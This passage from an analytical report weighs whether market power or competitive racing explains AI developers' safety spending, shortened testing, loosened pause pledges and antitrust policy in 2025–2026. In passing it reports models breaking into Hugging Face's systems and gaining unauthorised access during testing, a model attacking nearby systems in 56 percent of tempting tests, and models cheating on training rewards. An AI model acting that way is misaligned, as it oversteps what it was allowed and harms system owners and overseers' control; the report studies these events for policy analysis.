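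Estimates of safety spending depend on which jobs count as safety work. A developer may employ people to study deception in models, block accounts that misuse the models and stop thieves from copying them. All of these employees reduce harm, but only some would have "safety" in their job titles. An engineer who spends half the week making a coding agent follow instructions more reliably could be counted as one full safety worker or not counted at all.

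Headcount also leaves out spending on compute. At $1 million each, 300 people would cost $300 million a year. On the rough figures above, Anthropic alone now spends more than that on compute for safety research every quarter.

AI is also taking over some of the work. By the company's own index, Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Monitoring already needs few people for its size. IT之家 reported that Anthropic's systems flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further checks, and that about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. A developer could therefore maintain its safety work, or even increase it several times over, without hiring more safety staff.

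### Counting publications

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, tried to measure developers' priorities from what they publish. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 papers listed by Google DeepMind since 2023, then used a Google language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve through the results for each company.

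The safety share rose at OpenAI and slightly at Google DeepMind. It fell steadily at Anthropic, which surprised Finke, who wrote that someone judging only by recent output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally. But the companies' margins of error overlapped or nearly did. Anthropic's 86 posts average about 17 a year. If eight of 17 posts concern safety, the share is 47 percent, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way at 90 percent confidence.

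In a discussion of the cross-posted version, readers pointed out more serious problems with the study. It missed many safety papers that Anthropic publishes on a separate alignment blog. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of work in biology and other sciences, which lowers its safety share without taking anything away from safety research on language models. Developers also keep most of their research on frontier capabilities secret, so nobody can calculate what fraction of their research is about safety.

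Finke accepted much of this and called the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades developers on their practices, a much better version of the exercise. The share of Anthropic's posts about safety may have fallen only because the company had more products to write about. If a developer publishes ten safety posts and ten product posts one year, then ten safety posts and thirty product posts the next, its safety share halves even if it does just as much safety research.

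### Work that serves two purposes

Spending on safety is also hard to separate from spending on capabilities. When OpenAI stops a model from cheating on the tests that reward it during training, the model becomes less deceptive and also writes better code. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes defenders using Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. This protects the public, but it depends on Claude's ability to find flaws, which attackers want too.

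Several recent proposals to limit the compute that developers use for capabilities work have had to distinguish that work from safety work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) counts work as capabilities research if it improves capabilities at all, even when it also improves safety. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) also favors counting too much as capabilities work rather than too little, because a company under a limit would have a reason to relabel capabilities work as safety work.

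These definitions are better suited to setting a speed limit than to measuring safety spending. They exclude useful safety work that also makes models better, and Westover and Sheffield's non-capabilities category can include narrow product development, which isn't safety work.

Dean and Larsen illustrate their categories with an invented developer. It devotes 64 percent of its compute to capabilities research, 4 percent to other research, 4 percent to safeguard classifiers and 21 percent to customers, and the rest is idle. Even if all the other research is about safety, the company could describe its safety share in several ways:

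| What it counts as safety | Share of what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Other research | All compute | 4% |
| Other research | Research compute | 6% |
| Other research and classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| Other research and classifiers | Research and classifier compute | 11% |

A company that wants to look careful can report the last row without saying anything false. Partly for this reason, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) recommends that outside auditors verify such reports.

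The narrow definition may be more useful for the argument about market power. A developer has commercial reasons to do safety work that also improves its product, so spending on that work is weak evidence of whether it would protect people who aren't its customers. The incentive is weakest for work that makes a model safer without making it more attractive. Anthropic's 6 percent is closer to measuring this because it leaves out dual-purpose work.

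### Spending more without becoming safer

Spending on safety can rise even as its share of research compute falls. If safety had taken 12 percent of Anthropic's research compute in 2025, twice the share the company reported for July 2026, Anthropic would have spent about $490 million on safety compute that year. At 6 percent, the rough estimate for the third quarter of 2026 is an annual rate of $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion, about three times as much.

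Whether total safety spending or its ratio to capabilities spending matters more depends on the problem. Finding a fault in one model may cost about the same however much the developer spends on capabilities, so the total matters more. But if each new model is more capable and harder to control, a developer whose safety research grows more slowly than its capabilities research may be falling behind even as its safety budget triples.

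Spending also measures effort instead of results. If OpenAI found a way to run equally good monitors at half the cost, its overhead would fall from 20 to 10 percent and its models would be no less safe. Anthropic's real-time system blocked about one in every 47,000 agent actions in August 2026, or more than 20,000 out of a billion. That count doesn't show how many dangerous actions the system missed or how many harmless ones it stopped.

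The effect of safety compute also depends on where it comes from and when the developer uses it. In Gan's model, a developer that diverts chips from serving customers to safety research still reaches each new capability on the same date as it otherwise would. Diverting chips from capabilities research also slows development, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up. Early safety research is worth more because it protects against everything that follows.

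Gan again assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Concentrating safety research early in the period, and cutting services to customers by 11.5 percent over the whole period to make room for it, lowers that chance to 51 percent. Two developers could therefore report the same yearly share for safety but reduce the danger by quite different amounts.

### Does safety spending vary with market share?

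No available data link a developer's market share to its spending on safety. Only Anthropic has published the share of its research compute that goes to safety, and only for one week. Even if all five of the best-resourced developers published comparable figures for a year, the correlation between market share and safety spending would have to be at least 0.88, positive or negative, to pass the usual test of statistical significance with so few data points. Founders' beliefs could also explain any correlation, since developers whose founders worry about AI might spend more on safety whatever their market position.

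In Finke's data, Anthropic gained market share as the safety share of its publications fell, while OpenAI lost market share as the safety share of its publications rose. This could mean that market power reduces safety spending, but a fast-growing company also has more products to announce, and both companies were racing throughout. The data cover only two companies and are based on a count of blog titles, which isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

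OpenAI's pledge is equally ambiguous evidence. The company made it while its models led the market by a wide margin, and within a year had reportedly failed to keep it. OpenAI may have been able to break the promise because its customers had nowhere better to go, which would support the market-power argument, or it may have needed the chips to stay ahead of Google and Anthropic, which would support the argument that racing is to blame.

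Events in August 2026 give some evidence about what changes safety spending. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and paused training after an accident and a worrying test result, with no comparable change in its market share. Anthropic, a close rival, said that month that it had no need to slow down, according to Constantin. Market structure can't explain why the two companies reacted so differently, though it may affect how much each spends in an ordinary month.

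A better test would apply one definition of safety spending to the same companies over several years and compare their spending before and after a rival entered or a large group of customers became free to leave. Anthropic has said it expects its figures would shift if developers coordinated a slowdown. If its safety share rose under such an agreement while its market share and its customers' switching costs stayed the same, that would be evidence that racing had kept its safety share lower.

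## Have developers tested less or loosened their commitments, and why?

Leading developers have loosened several safety commitments since 2023, and OpenAI has reportedly cut the time it spends on some tests from months to days. These changes are easier to study than safety budgets because they can be dated and the companies have publicly explained many of them.

The two arguments about concentration predict different patterns. If market power leads developers to test less, a developer whose customers can't leave should test less even when no rival has released anything new, and the most dominant developers should be the most careless. If racing is the cause, cuts to testing should follow rivals' releases and be deepest at developers that are behind, while a developer with a secure lead should be the most careful.

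### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to examine new models. Some testers of o3, which OpenAI released that month, had less than a week, while testers of GPT-4 had six months before its release in March 2023. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

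A shorter test can be as good as a longer one if software does the work much faster than people did. A developer that frequently releases small upgrades also has less to check each time. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the work. A test lasting a few days could easily miss such abilities.

The timing fits the racing explanation. When OpenAI began testing GPT-4 in 2022, no rival sold anything comparable. In the first months of 2025, DeepSeek, xAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released strong new models. But OpenAI's market power had changed too. ChatGPT did not exist when the GPT-4 tests began, so few customers depended on OpenAI, whereas by 2025 it had hundreds of millions of users. Racing is the more natural explanation because it is the one the sources gave, but the comparison can't rule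 out that OpenAI also felt safer about disappointing its users.

### Models without reports

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a document describing how they tested it and what they found. In 2025 several of these documents came late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its safety document about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without one. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its document in August.

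Google said its model was still experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so didn't need a separate report. Neither company blamed a rival. A late report leaves customers without the test results during the weeks when many decide whether to adopt the model, but it doesn't prove that the developer skipped any tests.

These cases show no consistent relationship with market position. OpenAI had the most users, Google's model immediately took first place in a popular ranking, and xAI was a smaller company trying to catch up.

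### OpenAI's clause about rivals

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which risks require which tests and safeguards. OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3. The framework covers abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* linked this clause to growing competitive pressure.

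OpenAI may relax its requirements in response to a rival only if it first confirms what the rival has done, announces the change publicly, judges that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions prevent OpenAI from matching a careless competitor exactly, but they still let the least careful developer influence how careful OpenAI has to be. The more developers there are, the more likely one of them will be very careless.

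The clause is direct evidence that OpenAI expected rivals' behaviour to affect its own safeguards, but weaker evidence of commercial motives. Even a charity might want such a clause, because withholding a dangerous ability from OpenAI's customers protects the public less if that ability is already freely available elsewhere. Google DeepMind had made a similar argument two months earlier, when it described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry that would protect society only if every relevant developer adopted them.

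### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind. It defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic committed to pause if a model was about to reach a level before that level's safeguards were ready. By early 2026, eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

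On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with a version that no longer implies a pause. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model used to be a company commitment and is now one of the recommendations. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons.

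Anthropic's main reason for loosening its commitments was a collective action problem, in which each developer's caution does little good unless the others are cautious too. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

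Anthropic added that the situation "has not yet arisen", so its statement is a less plain admission of racing than it sounds. It loosened the promise because it expected to face such a choice, and it did not cite a particular release that had forced the change. Racing can therefore weaken a commitment well before a rival does anything, which makes the prediction about timing harder to test.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that have little to do with competitors:

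- The thresholds had turned out to be vague. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which was too little to show that they were dangerous and too much to show that they were safe. Longer laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time the trials ended.
- Governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness and growth. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade them to act.
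- A single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

A monopolist would also face the first and third problems, as well as an incentive that Williams and Freund describe. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it.

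Williams and Freund also argue that the old promise was weaker than many people believed. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors didn't match them. At first the footnote covered only an extreme emergency, but Anthropic broadened it in the second version. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, and they concluded that openly dropping the promise was better than keeping one Anthropic would not follow. They still worried that the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse.

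Anthropic says it developed better filters, at a reasonable cost, to comply with its old policy. A public promise can therefore increase safety investment while it lasts, so weakening it may matter even if no developer ever pauses.

### When Anthropic would still wait

Anthropic kept two promises to delay, both of which depend on its rivals. The promises apply to models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks. It may stop waiting once it believes it has lost its lead. If instead all the competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

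The first promise is almost what Armstrong and colleagues predicted, since the leader in their model uses its lead to improve safety. It also contradicts the simplest market-power prediction, because Anthropic promises the most care when it has the least competition. But Anthropic may never have to keep this promise, which applies only if it has a clear lead. The newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly tied in November 2026.

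The second promise is more likely to take effect in a small market, because a single careless competitor releases Anthropic from it. If each competitor has an 80 percent chance of meeting the standard, independently of the others, the chance that all of them meet it is 64 percent with two competitors and 33 percent with five. Merging developers or getting the careless one to improve would both make the promise more likely to take effect.

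Anthropic has since softened the change. In April 2026 it clarified that it could pause even when the policy didn't require it. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases to make its models safer. Anthropic's managers would make that decision at the time, knowing what the delay would cost.

### Grades and market position

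The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, grades developers twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven researchers and policy experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. They used evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey of the companies. Each reviewer gave letter grades against a fixed standard and chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the results.

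| Developer | Grade, Summer 2026 | Score | Grade, Winter 2025 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | No |

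Leading developers received the top three grades, and three companies with smaller market positions received failing grades. The market-power argument predicts the opposite if it is applied directly to companies of different sizes. Among the five developers in Epoch AI's estimates of compute use, the correlation between compute and score is about 0.76, below the 0.88 needed for statistical significance with only five companies.

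Wealthier companies can afford more safety staff and paperwork, whether or not their customers can leave. Sharing information accounts for ten of the 37 indicators, which favours companies that publish a lot. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* identified the four companies that ignored the survey, and these companies also got the four lowest scores. Their practices may be worse, or reviewers may have had less evidence of good practice.

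The index also reflects its reviewers' opinions, and Axios pointed out that several of them share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies like itself that release open-weight models and let customers build in their own safety controls. It called such models a "check" on the concentration of power.

The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits. Some made their pledges depend on competitors. The reviewers called this "moving goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

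The four companies include the strongest developers, but this is weak evidence for the market-power argument. Only companies that have made pledges can weaken them, so counting broken pledges makes companies that never made any look best. DeepSeek and Mistral had no full safety framework, and at xAI the reviewers found no procedure connecting dangerous test results to decisions about releasing a model.

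Changes in grades over time only partly support the racing explanation. xAI and DeepSeek, both behind the leaders, fell from D to F, which fits it. Meta was also behind, but it improved from D to D+ after publishing a more detailed framework. OpenAI's grade fell while it was near the front. A change of one grade step may reflect different indicators or reviewers as much as a change in conduct.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

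Neither account easily predicts what OpenAI did in the summer of 2026. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the company immediately stopped running frontier models on its research computers for any work that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. On 7 August, OpenAI publicly warned about Astra's hacking ability in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), although Astra had played no part in the break-in.

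OpenAI used its two-week pause in reinforcement learning to isolate its research systems from the internet and extend its monitoring. It restarted its largest planned run only on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In mid-August a significant number of other jobs were still waiting for safer systems. OpenAI wrote that the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no dollar total. On the rough assumptions in the previous section, the idle chips alone might have cost $110 million.

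The pause delayed Astra only briefly. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the critical level and released it two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning. In tests that tempted a model to attack nearby systems instead of solving its assigned task, OpenAI's previous model tried to do so 56 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed and ran these tests, but they suggest that the delay brought some safety benefit.

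If AI companies are racing, the one that is behind should be more reluctant to pause. In August, OpenAI paused even though it had lower revenue than Anthropic. Anthropic said it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to other systems during testing, after the company accidentally gave them internet access. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called the contrast a "script flip" because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company in public.

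The pause can be reconciled with racing. OpenAI knew it had an unusually strong model nearly ready, so it may have felt able to give up a few weeks of its lead for safety. Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic struggled in the third quarter relative to OpenAI, partly because Astra was impressive. Any customers OpenAI lost in August evidently didn't ruin its quarter. The pause also fits Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, in which a developer slows down once it believes the danger to its own profits is high enough. A public break-in at another company would raise OpenAI's estimate of that danger more than Anthropic's.

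Employees may also have mattered. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left OpenAI if there had been no pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. A researcher's threat to leave carries more weight when other frontier developers are hiring, so competition for staff can push a company towards caution. If there were only one frontier developer, unhappy researchers would have to give up frontier work to leave.

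The pause doesn't show that OpenAI had become more careful in every respect. In August the Financial Times reported that in July the company had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic did strengthen its monitoring. It told Fortune (2026) that it had built a tool similar to OpenAI's, so the two companies differed more about stopping training than about monitoring their models.

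### What Anthropic told investors

Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus Anthropic filed in October, says the company will not slow frontier AI development on its own, despite Amodei's call for a slowdown. Anthropic will host outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but it wants the rest of its proposals to apply across the industry. In the prospectus, it also describes a plan to use AI to build better AI and warns that it could lose to its rivals if the plan doesn't succeed.

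Companies fill their prospectuses with warnings because investors may sue if a risk is omitted. A statement that rivals could overtake Anthropic is therefore weak evidence by itself. The refusal to slow down unilaterally is stronger evidence because it matches Anthropic's February policy, which the company wrote for a different audience. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was also understating how much it would give up for safety, which would make sense in a document meant to sell shares.

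Shareholders couldn't easily force Anthropic to hurry. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally choose a majority of the board, and the founders control just over half the votes on most other matters. If Anthropic declines to slow down unilaterally, the most likely reasons are its founders' judgement and its need for revenue to pay its suppliers.

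Investors still influence the company through its share price, because it uses shares to hire and raise money. Mills (2026) argues in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that Anthropic and OpenAI have to keep offering better models to justify their valuations. Some of that pressure would remain if all the developers merged, because a monopolist's investors would also want growth, but they would have less reason to fear a month's delay.

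### How far the evidence identifies a cause

Timing alone can't show that a rival caused a cut. Suppose each of five developers releases an important model every three months, at random times. Its four rivals then release 16 a year between them. The chance that at least one of them came out in the 30 days before any given date is

1 − e^(−16 × 30/365) ≈ 73 percent.

Nearly three quarters of policy changes would come soon after a rival's release even if rivals had no influence on them. A convincing test would need the date when managers made each decision, which companies rarely disclose.

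Developers' stated reasons for loosening their commitments are weak evidence of their actual reasons. A company that loosened a pledge because its customers had nowhere else to go would be unlikely to say so, and blaming competitors is the most respectable excuse available. Suppose developers would blame rivals 90 percent of the time if racing were the real cause and 70 percent of the time if market power were. Someone who initially thought the two causes equally likely should raise the probability of racing only from 50 to 56 percent after hearing the excuse. Anthropic's promise to wait when it has a clear lead is better evidence than its explanations, because keeping that promise would cost the company money.

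A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and penalises them for breaking it. The law encourages fuller documents, and the Future of Life Institute saw developers publishing them as American and European deadlines approached. But the penalties also give companies a reason to remove ambitious promises. They are less likely to explain Anthropic's revision, because the company meets its legal duties through a separate document.

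Conviction is harder to distinguish from competitive pressure. Anthropic's leaders may sincerely believe that the world is safer if their company stays at the frontier, and so would refuse to fall behind even without a commercial motive. But staying at the frontier also serves the company's commercial interests, so its decisions look the same whichever motive is stronger. And a company that thinks itself the most responsible developer has this reason to hurry only if it has rivals.

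The evidence supports racing over market power as the reason developers loosened their pledges to pause. Their policies mention rivals, and Anthropic promised more care if its lead grew. The evidence on testing time also supports racing, but more weakly. OpenAI's pause suggests that an alarming accident can outweigh competition for a few weeks.

The market-power argument is strongest for ordinary faults that hurt customers, but none of this evidence tests it there, because pledges to pause mostly concern disasters that would harm people who aren't customers. Testing it would require comparing how long developers take to fix ordinary faults for customers who can leave and for customers who can't, and no developer publishes those times.

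## Which policies would strengthen the incentive, and at what cost?

A developer may neglect safety because its customers can't leave, because it fears a rival's next release, because outsiders can't check its work, or because third parties bear the harm. These problems need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

| Policy | Problem it addresses | Status in late 2026 | Main objection |
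|---|---|---|---|
| Merger control | Captive customers | In force | Can't undo existing market power |
| Limits on ties between cloud companies and developers | Captive customers, dependence on suppliers | Studied in the US, with no general ban | Developers would lose investment |
| Public compute | Cost of entry, weak outside research | Small programmes | Far too small for a frontier developer |
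| Joint limits on pace | Racing | Proposed | Resembles a cartel |
| Evaluators that developers don't choose | Dependent testing | Proposed | Trade secrets, few qualified evaluators |
| Liability and compulsory insurance | Harm to strangers | Some liability, no general duty to insure | Catastrophes exceed what anyone can pay |
| Mandatory risk assessment and testing | Harm to strangers | In force in the EU, narrower rules in California | Fixed costs favour large companies |

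### Freeing customers without adding racers

Merger control needs no new law. If Anthropic and OpenAI, with annualised revenues of $65 billion and $40 billion, were in a market worth $150 billion, a merger between them would add about 2,300 points to the HHI. Under their guidelines, American regulators presume harm from an increase of more than 100. But blocking a merger only prevents further concentration and doesn't reduce what already exists. Merger control also does little about a company that absorbs a rival without buying it. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the developer Inflection and paid to license its models. Britain's competition authority decided it could treat this as a merger, then cleared it.

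Limits on cloud companies' ties to developers would act further up the supply chain. Slawson's *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* describes how companies that dominate chips or cloud computing could use that position to take over AI services, for example by denying rivals what they need. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that rules set in advance would work better here than later lawsuits, and that parts of the industry are already stable enough to regulate. One such rule could forbid a cloud company from favouring its own model developers when chips are scarce. Anthropic described such favouritism to its investors as a risk.

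Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, replies that these partnerships are most likely an efficient division of labour, in which cloud companies supply money and computing while developers specialise in models. This is a strong objection to banning the investments, because there might be fewer independent developers without them. Amazon and Google together offered Anthropic up to $65 billion in April 2026, for example. The objection is weaker against a rule about who gets chips first, because that rule would still allow the investments.

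The Federal Trade Commission published its study of these partnerships in January 2025 but didn't ban them. Critics disagree about whether enforcers have been too slow or too eager. The AI Now Institute describes enforcers' own frustration at having done too little, too late about large technology companies. *Antitrust and AI* (2025), from ITIF, a think tank that favours innovation policy, calls heavy enforcement premature because the industry is growing and changing so fast. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Antitrust and National Security* warns that breakups and forced data-sharing may have unintended consequences, since a few private companies develop much of the AI that armed forces use.

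If these policies create new frontier developers, they may also intensify the race. The size of this effect depends on how close the new developers come to the leaders. In the contest for a prize of 100, a sixth equal firm would raise total spending on speed only from 80 to 83. In Gan's model of racing, by contrast, going from two developers to three raised the chance of catastrophe from 53 to 75 percent. A policy that turned a distant follower into a third close competitor could therefore be much more dangerous than one that added another follower.

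Easier switching avoids this problem because it frees customers without adding a developer. It also reduces what a developer loses by being cautious, since customers who leave during a delay can come back when the new model is ready. The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers move and bans switching fees from January 2027. This will help customers move their data, but a bank that has tuned its fraud checks to one model will still have to test them again on another, so common formats and shared tests would matter more.

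### What public compute could buy

Governments can also rent or build computing capacity and give it to people who couldn't otherwise afford it. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation started a pilot that combines government machines with capacity donated by technology companies. California's 2025 AI law provides for a plan to create a public cluster called CalCompute.

At $2 per chip-hour, a billion dollars a year would pay for about 57,000 H100s running continuously. That is roughly 3 percent of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025, too little to sustain a new frontier developer but enough for about twelve training runs of 10²⁶ operations. Academics could train large models with and without a safety method and compare them, which almost none can do now.

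Public compute is therefore a better remedy for weak outside research than for market power. Reserving it for safety work would avoid subsidising another company racing to build AI, although somebody would have to judge which projects qualify. If the capacity comes from developers or their investors, researchers depend on companies they may want to criticise.

### Agreeing to slow down

Amodei set out a three-step plan in September 2026. Companies would host embedded evaluators, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek safety cooperation with China while keeping its export controls. His November essay turned the plan into five principles for legislation. Besides embedded evaluators, he wants compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits; speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI designing its own successors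 without people); and a slower pace at the frontier. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable.

The US government has chosen a much lighter approach. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page text describes "four layers of controls and auditing", with roles for independent boards and external evaluators. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

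Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord's audits can lower risk by improving safety work, but they don't slow the race, because each developer still gains as much from speeding up. Gan finds that publishing every capability result immediately would slow the race. If all developers always worked from the same knowledge, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research. In practice, developers would publish late and keep some results secret, and foreign rivals would read whatever appeared.

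A joint limit on speed would go further, but competitors who agree to sell later or develop less may be breaking antitrust law. American courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition. Public safety counts for little in either case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to dangerous work, but the Court held that they couldn't defend a restriction by claiming that competition itself was unsafe. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

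An agreement between developers to delay releases is legally suspect because it can benefit them while harming their customers. In the earlier example, a week's delay cost a developer $130 million in lost sales if its rivals kept going, but only $13 million if it received the same money a week later. Delaying together would therefore spare each developer about nine tenths of the cost. Customers would still wait a week for a better model, and they would get nothing in return if the extra tests were a pretext.

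On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

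### How much does antitrust law deter safety work?

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may stop developers from testing models together, sharing information or pooling resources, even when the work is plainly beneficial. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that the law might also prevent a verified joint pause.

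Two cases suggest that antitrust concerns deter AI developers from working together on safety. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models but used only publicly released ones. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, relays the argument that antitrust worries may keep developers from testing each other's unreleased models. The second case concerns distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, told Congress that its member developers have discussed how to recognise distillation by Chinese companies but not how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) reports that he blamed antitrust concerns.

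Companies that want an exemption have a reason to exaggerate these fears, and commercial rivalry also discourages them from showing each other unreleased models. But the law became less certain in late 2024, when the US competition authorities withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors and did not replace them. In a later inquiry into new guidelines, the free-market group CEI asked for specific advice on AI safety.

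### The Banks–Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed an exemption in July 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information, help each other with listed risks, and agree to delay or limit AI development and releases. The risks include weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, AI that people can't control, and theft by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. The list does not include ordinary faults, such as a model that leaks customers' correspondence.

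Companies would have to prove that they acted only to reduce those risks, though an "insubstantial part" of the action could serve another purpose. Before agreeing to a delay, they would have to notify the Justice Department in writing. They wouldn't need its approval, but the Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the listed risks overall.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Senator Adam Schiff's office lists price-fixing and dividing up markets among the practices that stay illegal, but the clause in the bill that names them applies to information-sharing, not to agreed delays. Two developers could agree that one would release in spring and the other in autumn, and say this gave evaluators time to test each model properly. The agreement would also divide the year's new customers between them.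 A court might find that dividing customers was more than an insubstantial purpose of the agreement, but the bill doesn't explicitly prohibit such an arrangement.

The bill also allows agreements that limit testing or evaluation. Such limits could make sense for a dangerous experiment, but developers could also use them to avoid awkward results. Notices filed with the Justice Department would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so customers and outside evaluators might never learn of an agreement. Publishing each notice after a fixed period would improve the bill at little expense.

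The bill has made limited progress. It was introduced in the Senate on 23 July 2026 (AIP, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, 2026). Representative Bob Latta had already offered similar wording as a House amendment (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). Senators had also secured a narrow antitrust exemption at one stage of negotiations over that year's defence legislation (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026).

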